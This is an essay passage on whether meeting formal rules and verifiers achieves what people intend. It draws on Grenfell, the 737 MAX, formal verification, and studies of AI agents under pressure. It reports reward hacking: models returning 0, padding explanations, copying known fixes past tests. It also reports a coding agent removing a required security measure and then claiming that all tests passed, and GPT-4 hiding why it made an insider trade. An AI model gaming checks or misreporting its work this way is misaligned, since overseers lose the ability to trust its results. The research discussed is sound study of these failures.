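Fire codes are harder because one rule depends on several others. To check whether a room has enough exits, a program has to find the building's use, look up how much floor area the code allows per person, calculate how many people the room can hold and then measure the doors. A 200 m² room holds 200 people at one square metre per person but only 20 at ten, so a mistake about the building's use could make far too few exits look sufficient. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh et al., 2026) reports that a system that follows such chains correctly answered 84.3 percent of 679 questions about fire safety codes. That accuracy is too low for the system to replace a reviewer, though it would still help one.

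Wan and colleagues mention a small discrepancy that shows how even a plain number can involve judgement. Their system checks designs against a US energy standard with separate editions in imperial and metric units. Where one edition gives 25,000 square feet, or about 2,323 square metres, the other gives 2,300 square metres. A building of 2,310 square metres is therefore above the metric figure but below the imperial one. Somebody chose a round number over a closer conversion, and a verifier has to follow one edition or the other.

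### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people (*Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report*, the UK government's 2025 response to the public inquiry). The fire spread up the outside of the building through new cladding panels, which had a polyethylene core between thin sheets of aluminium.

A performance rule in English law required the external walls of a building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height, use and position. The Grenfell Tower inquiry concluded in 2019 that the tower's walls broke this rule and had actively helped the fire to spread.

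But few designers work directly from a rule that general. Most used the official guidance, Approved Document B, which accepted a Class 0 rating for the outer surface of tall buildings. The rating was based on tests of small samples that measured how flames spread across the surface and how much heat the material gave off. A panel with a metal face could do well in those tests even if its core would burn fiercely once a fire reached it. A certificate for the panels used at Grenfell stated that they could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface.

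The walls therefore broke the performance rule, and the guidance was also wrong, because its test did not measure what the rule was for. The builders also departed from the guidance, which called for insulation of limited combustibility in tall buildings unless the whole wall had passed a large-scale fire test. Much of the tower's insulation was combustible foam, and nobody had tested that wall. The inquiry's final report, in 2024, also found that the panels' manufacturer had concealed poor results from its own fire tests.

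A verifier that checked surface ratings would have approved the panels. An AI system searching for the cheapest cladding with a Class 0 rating might well have selected them. This would be specification gaming without intent to deceive.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia and another in Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

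Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate by mistake, and classed this hazard as "major", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). "Major" is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the class determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing chose it partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and take the right action without exceptional skill. Guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed manufacturers to assume this.

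Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the fault's other effects. On the real flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few.

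The assumption had some basis. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that MCAS used. But they switched it off only after MCAS had activated several times.

On this evidence, the standard was incomplete. The NTSB found Boeing's assumptions consistent with the FAA's guidance, which did not clearly direct manufacturers to test how pilots would respond to several alerts at once. Other failures contributed. The FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the aircraft's safety issues. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS while the agency was deciding what training crews needed. Better guidance on alerts would not have prevented that deception, though it might have exposed the danger anyway.

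### What committees learn from accidents

Defenders of standards can reply that human raters would have done no better, and on rare dangers they are clearly right. A passenger comparing two rides can tell which was smoother, but not which driving system is more likely to cause a rare fatal accident. Even road tests can miss such dangers. If a system causes one fatal accident per million hours on average, a million-hour test still has about a 37 percent chance of recording none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the software would mean starting again. A standards committee can draw on physics and on decades of accidents across whole industries.

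The claim that committees revise standards when they learn something is weaker. According to the Grenfell inquiry, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a large test for the government in 2001. The government kept the results confidential and left Class 0 in the guidance for the next 16 years. In aviation, the FAA and industry warned in a joint 2002 study that manufacturers had no good way to estimate how often crews would make mistakes, and the NTSB was still asking for better methods in 2019.

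Even a fast revision may not prevent another accident. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The second crash came four months later. Flight data suggest that its crew used the switches, but the aircraft remained hard to control, and shortly before impact the switches no longer seemed to be in the cutout position.

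Major accidents do eventually change the rules, but at Grenfell the change came after the people the standard was supposed to protect had died. The British government has since accepted all the inquiry's recommendations to it, and *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* lists clearer guidance among the progress made.

Some parts of a standard hold up better than others in conditions the committee never saw. The physics in the RSS formula still applies on ice, but the braking figures for a dry road do not. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is on dry road and brakes at 8 m/s², the safe gap at 20 m/s grows from 56.5 metres to 117. The formula gives the right gap only if the car's software accounts for the ice. If the front car hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, it slows far faster than b_max, so the guarantee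 no longer applies.

One sensible precaution is to have the system recognise cases outside its assumptions. The Singapore checkers can label parts of a building for a manual check, such as any parking bay with a side of 10 metres or more, which is probably a modelling error. This works when someone has anticipated the kind of oddity that might occur and an expert has time to look at it. There is usually time to get an engineer's opinion on a building, but not when a car is approaching a pile-up.

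An AI designer could also create the unfamiliar conditions itself. If it tries thousands of material combinations to find the cheapest wall that passes, it will probably reach some that the committee never considered, and those that exploit a weakness in the test will tend to rank among the cheapest. Burning a full-size sample of the chosen design would catch many of these, as the 2001 test did, but someone has to pay for the burn test and act on the result.

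## What formal verification shows about specifications that miss the intent

A proof about a computer program can cover every possible input, while a fire test covers only the samples that someone burns. Suppose the specification for a tax program requires that the refund never exceed the overpayment. A proof could show that the program follows this rule on every return, but a program that always refunds nothing would also pass. Formal verification is therefore a good way to test the correctness premise, the claim that meeting the rules achieves what people wanted them for. A proof mostly settles whether the system meets its specification, so engineers can focus on whether the specification was right.

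### What a proof takes for granted

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, provided that everything in the trusted base is correct. The trusted base includes the software that checks the proof, the hardware the program runs on, and the proof's assumptions about the program's environment, such as networks and disks. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also includes the specification itself, which developers often review by hand and then trust.

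seL4, one of the best-known verified programs, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its C code does what its specification requires. For some processors they have extended the proof to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The proofs also rule out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

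seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what is left to trust. On ARM processors this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the hardware itself, and any device that can write directly to memory. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so one program might still infer a secret from how long another takes to run. seL4's summary of its proofs adds that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

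That list is still very short compared with a whole operating system, and there is good evidence that proofs work where they apply. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs for three years and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code from a valid program.

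CompCert, one of the compilers tested, comes with a proof that its compiled code behaves like the original program. The errors testers found in it were in parts the proof didn't cover. A blog post, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), quotes their conclusion that CompCert had none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler, and that about six CPU-years of testing found no wrong code from the version then in development.

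Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several servers. Over more than eight months they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols the developers had proved correct.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | One system's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request only once |
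| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupt signal could lead a tool to accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the proved parts to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

If the request in the first example were a payment, a duplicated message could make the servers process it twice without violating the specification. The faulty components typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing toolkit the researchers built for them detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern resembles CompCert's.

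All of these bugs arose by accident, but training a model against a verifier amounts to searching for behaviour that satisfies the specification while defeating its purpose.

### A model that learned to return zero

For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny. Each task included an English description and a formal specification. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. As in Ma and colleagues' experiment, the reward function penalised changes to the specification and tricks that skip the proof. The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so between 53 and 58 percent of the programs verified after training.

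Tan then read some of the programs. In a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's program returned 0. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification defined a helper function with the formula a × b − a − b + 1 and required the result to match the helper's output. The model's program just called the helper.

Tan treats both as specification gaming, but they are different. The cowbell program gives wrong answers, so the correctness premise clearly fails. The farm program gives the right answer for every farm, so a client would have no complaint, but it is a poor training exercise because the model learns nothing about working out a formula. Many tax rules contain their own formulas, and a tax program should simply apply them. Tan inspected the outputs for only five held-out tasks at each checkpoint, so it is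 unclear how much of the 0.581 came from either kind of shortcut.

He next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how faithfully the specification matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. He kept 1,149 and rejected some of the others because they were too easy, not because their specifications were bad. The filter relied on a language model's opinion of what each task was meant to achieve, the kind of judgement a formal verifier was supposed to make unnecessary.

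On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 doesn't measure how much gaming there had been, because scores would probably have been lower on the filtered tasks even if the model had never gamed anything. The first set of tasks came from a single collection of programming exercises, while the filtered set came from eight collections, left out the easiest tasks and required a different output format.

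A larger model did better on the filtered tasks when it could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times. Training raised its success rate from 5.4 to 31.1 percent. The thesis's abstract gives the starting figure as 9.7 percent, but that appears to be the smaller model's final score on a single attempt.

### Does training always widen the gap?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that every verifier will eventually run into this problem. Tests, checklists and reward models can only approximate a person's intent, because nobody can measure it directly. People also can't state everything they want in advance, and they often notice a missing requirement only when an output breaks it. Training widens the gap between the reward and the intent, because a model that gets better at earning the reward also gets better at earning it in unintended ways.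 The paper concludes that no fixed reward can keep working as models improve, so developers have to keep improving the verifier as well.

Their best evidence comes from training a model to repair software, with each project's tests as the verifier. Some attempts passed the tests by a shortcut, such as finding the original developers' fix online. In a second run, a monitor read a record of all the model's actions and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. The table shows average results on three benchmarks. The last column is the sum of the first two.

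| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the first model, even though the second passed far more often without a detected shortcut. The 0.6 percent is probably too low, because the same monitor guided the training and measured the result, and any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate pass. Some shortcuts resemble the farm program, because a fix copied from the original developers may well work.

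These results support the team's advice to keep improving verifiers, but the claim that training inevitably widens the gap is too strong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim in a setting where the true reward can be calculated exactly. The researchers used software policies that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A program can check all 124,416 combinations of feature values and determine which features mattered to each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions, using a different flawed verifier in each training run, and also scored every explanation with the exact verifier.

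Leaving aside small penalties, the true score for an explanation is

2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the cited features that mattered and R is the share of the features that mattered that the explanation cites. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Suppose three features mattered. An explanation that cites those three has a true score of 1. One that cites them and five irrelevant features has a P of 0.375 and an R of 1, so it scores about 0.55. The flawed verifier gives both full marks.

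The model learned to pad its explanations. By the end of training, the flawed verifier gave them an average score of 0.94, while their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87. When a verifier checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision, almost every attempt earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

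But some flawed verifiers did no harm. One that didn't distinguish certain similar features still produced true scores of 0.81 and 0.84 in two runs, because it rarely scored a worse explanation above a better one. The gap widened when the verifier overrated something the model could easily do, such as citing more features. The padding verifier lowered the true score relative to exact training in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, though the size of the drop varied a lot. The experiments covered only small models and mainly one artificial task, so they can't show how often real specifications have harmful flaws.

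### Gödel's theorem and the NIST proof

*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it has a given behaviour, as long as some programs have that behaviour and others don't. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to guardrails, checks that decide whether to run a program that an AI agent has written. It proves that no guardrail can be both sound (blocking every dangerous program) and complete (blocking only dangerous programs).

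A guardrail can be sound even if it blocks some safe programs. Dafny makes this tradeoff by rejecting any program it can't prove correct, including some that are correct. Rice's theorem explains why verifiers sometimes reject correct programs, but it is irrelevant to the cowbell task, where the verifier's decision was right and the specification was missing a requirement.

People call such a specification incomplete, which can be confused with the incompleteness in Gödel's 1931 theorem. Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms cover enough arithmetic, then some true statements cannot be proved from them. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves others unprovable. The cowbell specification is only missing a requirement, and someone who knows how to calculate the right answer can close the gap by adding it.

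In June 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof based on Gödel's work that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt. An adversarial prompt is one written to make an AI system break its rules. The journal version is Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and Vassilev (2025) sets out the full argument in an earlier version. It starts with a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof, and with a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts. It then considers statements of this form about a forbidden prompt x:

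every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so for any n there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program of n bits or fewer outputs. Suppose the checker could confirm this for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted a proof for some prompt x, and output x. The program would need only a fixed amount of code plus enough bits to write down n. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20 bits, and the whole program takes perhaps 10,000. A program far shorter than a million bits would therefore output x, which contradicts what the checker had just confirmed. So for large enough n, the checker can never confirm a statement of this kind, even though many are true.

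Gregory Chaitin published this result in 1974. But it concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a guardrail only has to determine whether the policy forbids the prompt. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt longer than 100 characters. One line of code can enforce it perfectly, even though it forbids infinitely many prompts and Vassilev's theorem applies to it as much as to any other policy. His conclusion that some adversarial prompt will evade any policy therefore does not follow from the theorem.

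Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list could in principle record which ones the policy forbids. He points out that this list would be impossibly large, but that limit is practical rather than logical.

*Pandora's Toolbox* proves the narrower claim that a finite blacklist of programs can't cover an infinite set of dangerous ones. But a general rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the 100-character limit does.

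Neither Vassilev's theorem nor Gödel's shows that a specification for tax returns or option prices has to miss its intent. NIST's practical advice to search constantly for new attacks, update guardrails and plan for quick recovery when an attack succeeds is still sensible. The record of successful attacks and the ambiguity of human language, both of which Vassilev describes, are better reasons to follow it than either theorem.

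### Testing a specification before training on it

Because the gaps are ordinary omissions, developers can look for them before training. *SpecRL* scored specifications by how many wrong outputs they rejected. Developers can also search for wrong programs that a specification accepts.

In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) removed one requirement from the specification of each of 12 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. He then asked four language models for programs that would satisfy the weakened specification but give wrong answers. The models succeeded in 59 percent of trials when they made three independent attempts, and in 27 percent when they saw the results of compiling, verifying and testing each attempt before making the next.

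Agrawal argues that this kind of feedback pushes a model to correct its program, which removes the evidence of a gap. When he kept the same back-and-forth but replaced the feedback with blank results, the models succeeded in 49 percent of trials, so most of the difference seems to come from the feedback's content. However, the effect did not appear in his tests with Dafny and Lean.

Agrawal also measured the effect of leaving a requirement out of a specification. Claude Sonnet 5 made 48 attempts to write programs from these weakened specifications. The verifier accepted 42, but only 14 still passed after he restored the missing requirement. After he used the wrong programs to repair the specifications, 39 of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 44 for the original complete specifications. A wrong program that passes is therefore useful evidence of what to add. But Agrawal could recognise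 the wrong programs because he had test cases with known answers, which an accountant would have to supply for a new tax rule.

The verifier's own code can also be faulty. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) recommends fuzzing it, which means testing it on large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. One experiment used a checker for arithmetic answers that accepted any response whose first number was right, even if the final answer was wrong. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and reading numbers more strictly cut it to zero. A simple search using only the rewards exploited the faulty checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

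Ray planted those faults himself, but he also tested an existing open-source checker, math-verify. It accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, and all 10 mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray warns that strict checkers may reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats, though in this test both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses.

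A specification can also contradict what people asked for, in which case no honest answer will pass. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a coding agent that faced a corrupted test. To pass it, the agent removed a security measure that the task description had told it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed. The paper's system looks for such contradictions before the coding agent starts work. One AI agent translates the description into Lean without seeing the tests, another translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. The system then tries to prove in Lean that no program could satisfy both.

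Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the system proved a contradiction in 51.1 percent of 349 software tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. It caught another 5.9 percent by running the translated description, wrongly cleared 8.1 percent and reached no verdict on the rest. A panel of five model judgements, without any proof, wrongly cleared 39.8 percent. The system raised false alarms on 6 percent of tasks with the original tests.

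The proofs can be relied on only if the translations are faithful. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 successful proofs by hand and found that 52 rested on faithful translations, two on weak ones and six on spurious ones. They also examined 99 wrong verdicts, none of which came from Lean's proof checker. As in the distributed systems, the mistakes were at the boundary of the proof, and 69 percent of the wrong verdicts arose in the step that connects the description to the tests.

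This method would also miss the cowbell problem, because a program that calculates the right answer satisfies both the description and the requirement that the result be zero or more, which leaves no contradiction to prove. Developers therefore need to look for wrong programs that pass, which show that a specification is too weak, as well as for proofs that no program can pass, which show that it is contradictory.

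Arunkumar and colleagues suggest testing the verifier on known good and bad outputs before training. They measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. The exact verifier never did. The error rate was 50 percent, the same as chance, for the verifier that checked only the decision, and 21 percent for the padding verifier. The verifier that confused similar features, and did no harm in training, had an error rate of only 3 percent. The error rate alone doesn't show how training will fail, so the researchers also check whether the verifier's scores tend to be too high and how quickly a short trial run reaches the maximum reward.

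The developer of a tax system could do something similar with a few hundred pairs of returns ranked by accountants. People would still compare outputs, but they would do so to test the verifier rather than to train the system.

### Formal specifications and learned reward models

A learned reward model can fail in the same way as a weak specification, because the model being trained can find answers that score well without being good. In either case, a developer can't detect the problem from the score and has to compare the outputs with something other than the reward. Tan's reward and the padding verifier's reward both rose while some outputs were useless or getting worse.

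When someone does look, a gap in a formal specification is often easier to recognise than a failure of training on human approval, because that training, as described earlier, can make the people who inspect the answers worse at spotting mistakes. Anyone who understands the cowbell task can see that a program that returns 0 is wrong. Tan's programs also became short and repetitive during training, which was a warning sign. But a formal gap is obvious only to someone who knows what the right answer looks like. Few taxpayers would notice a missing exception in a tax specification, and the affected returns would look normal.

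Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment also shows that a formal check is not always safer. In one run, a language model judged which features each explanation cited, and the true score stayed level with that of exact training. The formal check on whether the cited features were sufficient did much worse. However, the language model's task was narrow, because the exact formula still calculated the reward. A language model that judged the whole explanation might have been much easier to fool.

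Formal specifications have a clearer advantage in repairs. Someone who finds a gap can add the missing requirement, rerun the verifier on every stored output and see exactly which verdicts change. The requirement then applies to every future output. To repair a learned reward model, developers usually have to collect more comparisons and retrain it, which can change its scores for answers it used to judge correctly.

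Developers can sometimes change what the judge evaluates. The Qwen team used language models to score web pages from their code and screenshots, and the model in training learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then switched to a judge that scored recordings of each page in use. Code length stayed stable after that, and the pages scored better on held-out tasks.

The advantage in repairs depends on whether someone can state the missing requirement, which is easy for the cowbell task but not for a standard such as good character.

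## When the rule and the preference disagree

Anyone can add a missing requirement to a specification, but they first have to decide that it belongs there, and people may disagree. The main premise is that rules should take precedence over people's preferences whenever the two conflict. One way to test this is to ask, for each kind of conflict, which is better evidence of what the system should do.

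### Four conflicts

Suppose a client tells an AI tax system to leave $20,000 of cash income off her return. The rule that she must report it is the better guide, because other taxpayers bear the cost and her preference doesn't reflect their interests. The case for a rule is weaker when it protects only the person who wants to break it. For example, an investment adviser might limit retired clients to holding 20 percent of their savings in shares. A client with a generous pension can afford bigger losses than the rule's drafters assumed, and she knows her circumstances better than they did.

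Raters may also prefer a fluent answer that breaks a rule. For a client with an income of $550,000, the deduction for state and local taxes is capped at $25,000. One letter warmly and clearly tells the client that they can deduct $40,000, and another gives the correct figure in two stiff sentences. Raters who don't know about the cap may well choose the first letter. But they presumably want correct advice, and most would switch if someone told them about the cap. The rule is therefore better evidence of what the raters want than their original choice.

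Sometimes a rule permits what nearly everyone thinks is wrong. Suppose a client has a $100,000 gain and buys two contracts that move in opposite directions, so she can win or lose little overall. By December one is down $100,000 and the other is up by the same amount. She closes the losing contract, sets the loss against her gain and owes no tax on it that year. In January she closes the winning one, and she can do the same again the next December. The US Congress restricted such schemes in 1981. A verifier that checks the letter of the law will pass the return until a legislature acts or a court reads the statute by its purpose and disallows the scheme.

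Public opinion is better evidence than the rule that such a scheme is wrong. The client likes the scheme, so her ratings wouldn't show the problem, and replacing the rule with user feedback would make no difference. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to make the "maximum profit legally" would find all sorts of novel hacks, some of them beyond human understanding. Giving rules priority over preferences doesn't help, since the hacks break no rule. A developer could use preferences to choose among the permitted returns, but would have to ask people other than the client.

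Finally, a rule may forbid what nearly everyone thinks is right. For example, a child runs into the road and a self-driving car can't brake in time. The opposite lane is empty, but the car's rules forbid it to cross the solid line. Nearly everyone would cross, and their judgement is better evidence of what the car should do than a rule meant to prevent head-on collisions. Many legal systems would excuse a driver who did this, so the mistake may be in the program's version of the rule and not in the law. But adding an exception for emergencies is risky, because users can describe almost anything as an emergency.

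### Weighing the rule or putting it first

Suppose answer A has a preference score of 0.9 and breaks a rule, while answer B scores 0.6 and complies. If the system subtracts a penalty λ for the breach, A wins when 0.9 − λ is greater than 0.6, so when λ is below 0.3. Setting λ at 1 is enough for B to win, but if training finds a version of A that scores 3.0, that version wins at any λ below 2.4. A learned score may have no upper limit, so a rule-breaking answer can score high enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. The multiplier method would raise λ in response, but it usually controls breaches on average, not in each decision.

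Under strict priority, the system compares the answers on compliance first and uses the score only to break ties. B wins whether A scores 0.9, 3.0 or 3,000. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026), which compares ways of ranking applicants, calls this ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way. A scoring rule, by contrast, lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another.

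Weighing can give the same results as strict priority if the developer limits the scores. When every score lies between 0 and 1, a higher score can't make up for a penalty greater than 1. With several ranked rules, each penalty has to exceed the sum of the lower penalties plus the range of scores, so 2, 4 and 8 would work for three rules. This soon becomes impractical, because if the penalties keep doubling, the top one for 30 rules is more than a billion, and differences in preference would be tiny beside it.

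Strict priority can't decide between options that all break a rule, as can happen with the zip rule and the right of way on German roads, unless someone has ranked the rules. It also enforces a mistaken rule, such as the overly strict one for volatility surfaces, however strong the evidence against it. Weighing would let strong enough market evidence override that rule, but it also lets a strong enough preference override a sound one.

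### Formal Raising

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, apply strict priority to ethical values. Developers write each value as a property that a program can check, give it a priority and mark some properties as hard. For each action a and priority level Π, the program computes

V_Π(a) = the number of properties at level Π that a violates

It compares the number of violations for two actions at each level, starting from the highest, and chooses the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ.

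In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would violate the rule to protect life (priority 100), and lying would violate the rule to be truthful (priority 50). Only the truth violates a rule at level 100, so the program chooses the lie and records that it violated truthfulness. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, because it follows from the ranking.

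The same reasoning would let a car cross the solid line to avoid the child, if the line rule has a lower priority than protection of life. Marking the line rule as hard reverses the result, because the program rejects any action that breaks a hard property if another action breaks none. Protection of life is not hard in the program that Drechsler and Plump published, so the car would stay in its lane and hit the child.

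Their own list of values has this problem. Non-discrimination is a hard rule and protection of life isn't, so an action that endangers a life ranks above one that saves it by discriminating. They illustrate the hard rule with a choice between discrimination and a minor inconvenience, where the result is easy to accept. They stress that the ranking is only an example, but it shows how a short, sensible-looking list can have unintended consequences.

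If two actions have the same counts at every level, the program reports that its values don't settle the case. Developers can then ask a person, add a property or choose on other grounds. Reporting the tie is more honest than choosing arbitrarily, but ties may occur constantly in some fields. For example, a program given only the no-arbitrage conditions would rank all permitted option prices equally.

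Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the guarantee depends on an accurate description of the situation. Before the program can compare two messages to a customer, something has to decide whether each one is manipulative. Each property also either applies or doesn't, so a one-in-a-million risk of death counts either as much as certain death or not at all. They have written the program that compares actions but have not yet used it to train a model.

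### The Decision-Evaluation Paradox

A system can also reach the required outcome in every case and still break a rule about how to decide. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) divides a decision into the facts of the case, the policy the decision-maker applies to all cases, and the outcome. A requirement can refer to any of these.

Their smallest example has two cases and two outcomes. In tax terms, suppose a professional body requires retired clients to use a preparer whose policy is never to claim a doubtful deduction, and business clients to use one whose policy is always to claim it. A developer builds a single system that leaves out doubtful deductions for retired clients and claims them for businesses. Every return has the outcome the professional body wanted. But the system's policy is to claim for businesses only, which is neither "never"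 nor "always", so every decision it makes breaks the requirement the developer used to design it.

The paradox can arise only when the acceptable policy depends on the case or the outcome, which is probably rare in the rules that specialist systems follow. It doesn't affect requirements that refer only to the policy, or those that refer only to the facts and the outcome, such as the overpayment rule and the no-arbitrage conditions.

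Two related results probably matter more in practice. If two requirements always demand the same outcomes, a model trained only on facts and outcomes can't learn which one to follow, even if it sees every possible case. And when people can't see a system's policy, the system can give each of them a different explanation that fits both the outcome and that person's principles, without having used any of the policies it describes. A tax system could tell an inspector that it followed the rule and tell the client that it followed her wishes. An auditor would have to check what the system does in other cases to find out which explanation, if either, is true.

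### What models do under pressure

Whether rules should override preferences is a separate question from whether AI systems follow the rules. In a 2023 simulation, GPT-4 managed a portfolio under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and hid the reason for it. More recent experiments test many more models and vary who applies the pressure.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in which an agent did work such as managing investments, advising clients or setting wages. In about a third of the cases the user asked the agent to break a rule, in another third someone else, such as a manager, asked it to, and in the rest the agent had only a performance target. Across all cases, the share of actions that broke a rule ranged from 8.5 to 40.6 percent, depending on the model.

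One rule limited how much of a risky asset a portfolio could hold. No model exceeded the limit when the user asked it to. When given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit 92 and 94 percent of the time, and two others did so more than 30 percent of the time. Across all the cases, though, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked. In separate runs of 30 rounds, some agents followed the rules at first but began to break them as their targets rose.

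People can take advantage of agents that break rules to reach a goal. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants delegate tasks to machines in games where cheating paid. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, the researchers put the cheating rate at about 25 percent when people gave the machine explicit rules and over 85 percent when they gave it a goal. Similarly, a client who tells an agent to "minimize my tax burden" and doesn't ask how never has to state a preference for breaking the law.

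In *Copyright-Bench*, Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) tested agents on copyright law and compared them with people. They asked the agents to choose pictures for commercial web pages, merchandise and investor presentations. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, and each file's data recorded its copyright status. The table shows how often people and three of the 11 models chose a copyrighted picture for a web page.

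| | No mention of copyright | Asked to respect copyright | In a hurry | In a hurry and told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

An agent that ignored copyright would choose a copyrighted picture about half the time, so Llama-4-Scout's first result is what we would expect if it ignored copyright. In about 45 of 100 sampled violations by three models, the agent had never checked the file's data. Telling the agent not to worry about licences raised the violation rate for all four open-weight models but lowered it for all seven proprietary ones. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright may prompt the proprietary models to comply. That might also explain why no model exceeded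 the investment limit when the user asked it to. The human figures are rough because the 176 participants were spread over 12 conditions, with about 15 in each.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), a company's AI purchasing assistant had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the assistant's instructions stated that the law "requires" certified suppliers, 10 of the 12 models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the price difference, so breaking the law would save money on average. Compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4, though five models still always complied.

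Pressure from colleagues had larger effects. When an employee mentioned an urgent deadline and the fine was small, no model complied with the regulation more than 9 percent of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, and the others complied 0 to 45 percent of the time. However, in these tests the assistant was told only that a regulation covered such purchases, not that it required certified suppliers. Some models may have interpreted the regulation as optional, so the low rates are weaker evidence of willingness to break the law than they appear.

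Emergency exceptions are hard to write because they should let a driving system cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child, but not let a purchasing assistant break a regulation to get toner sooner.

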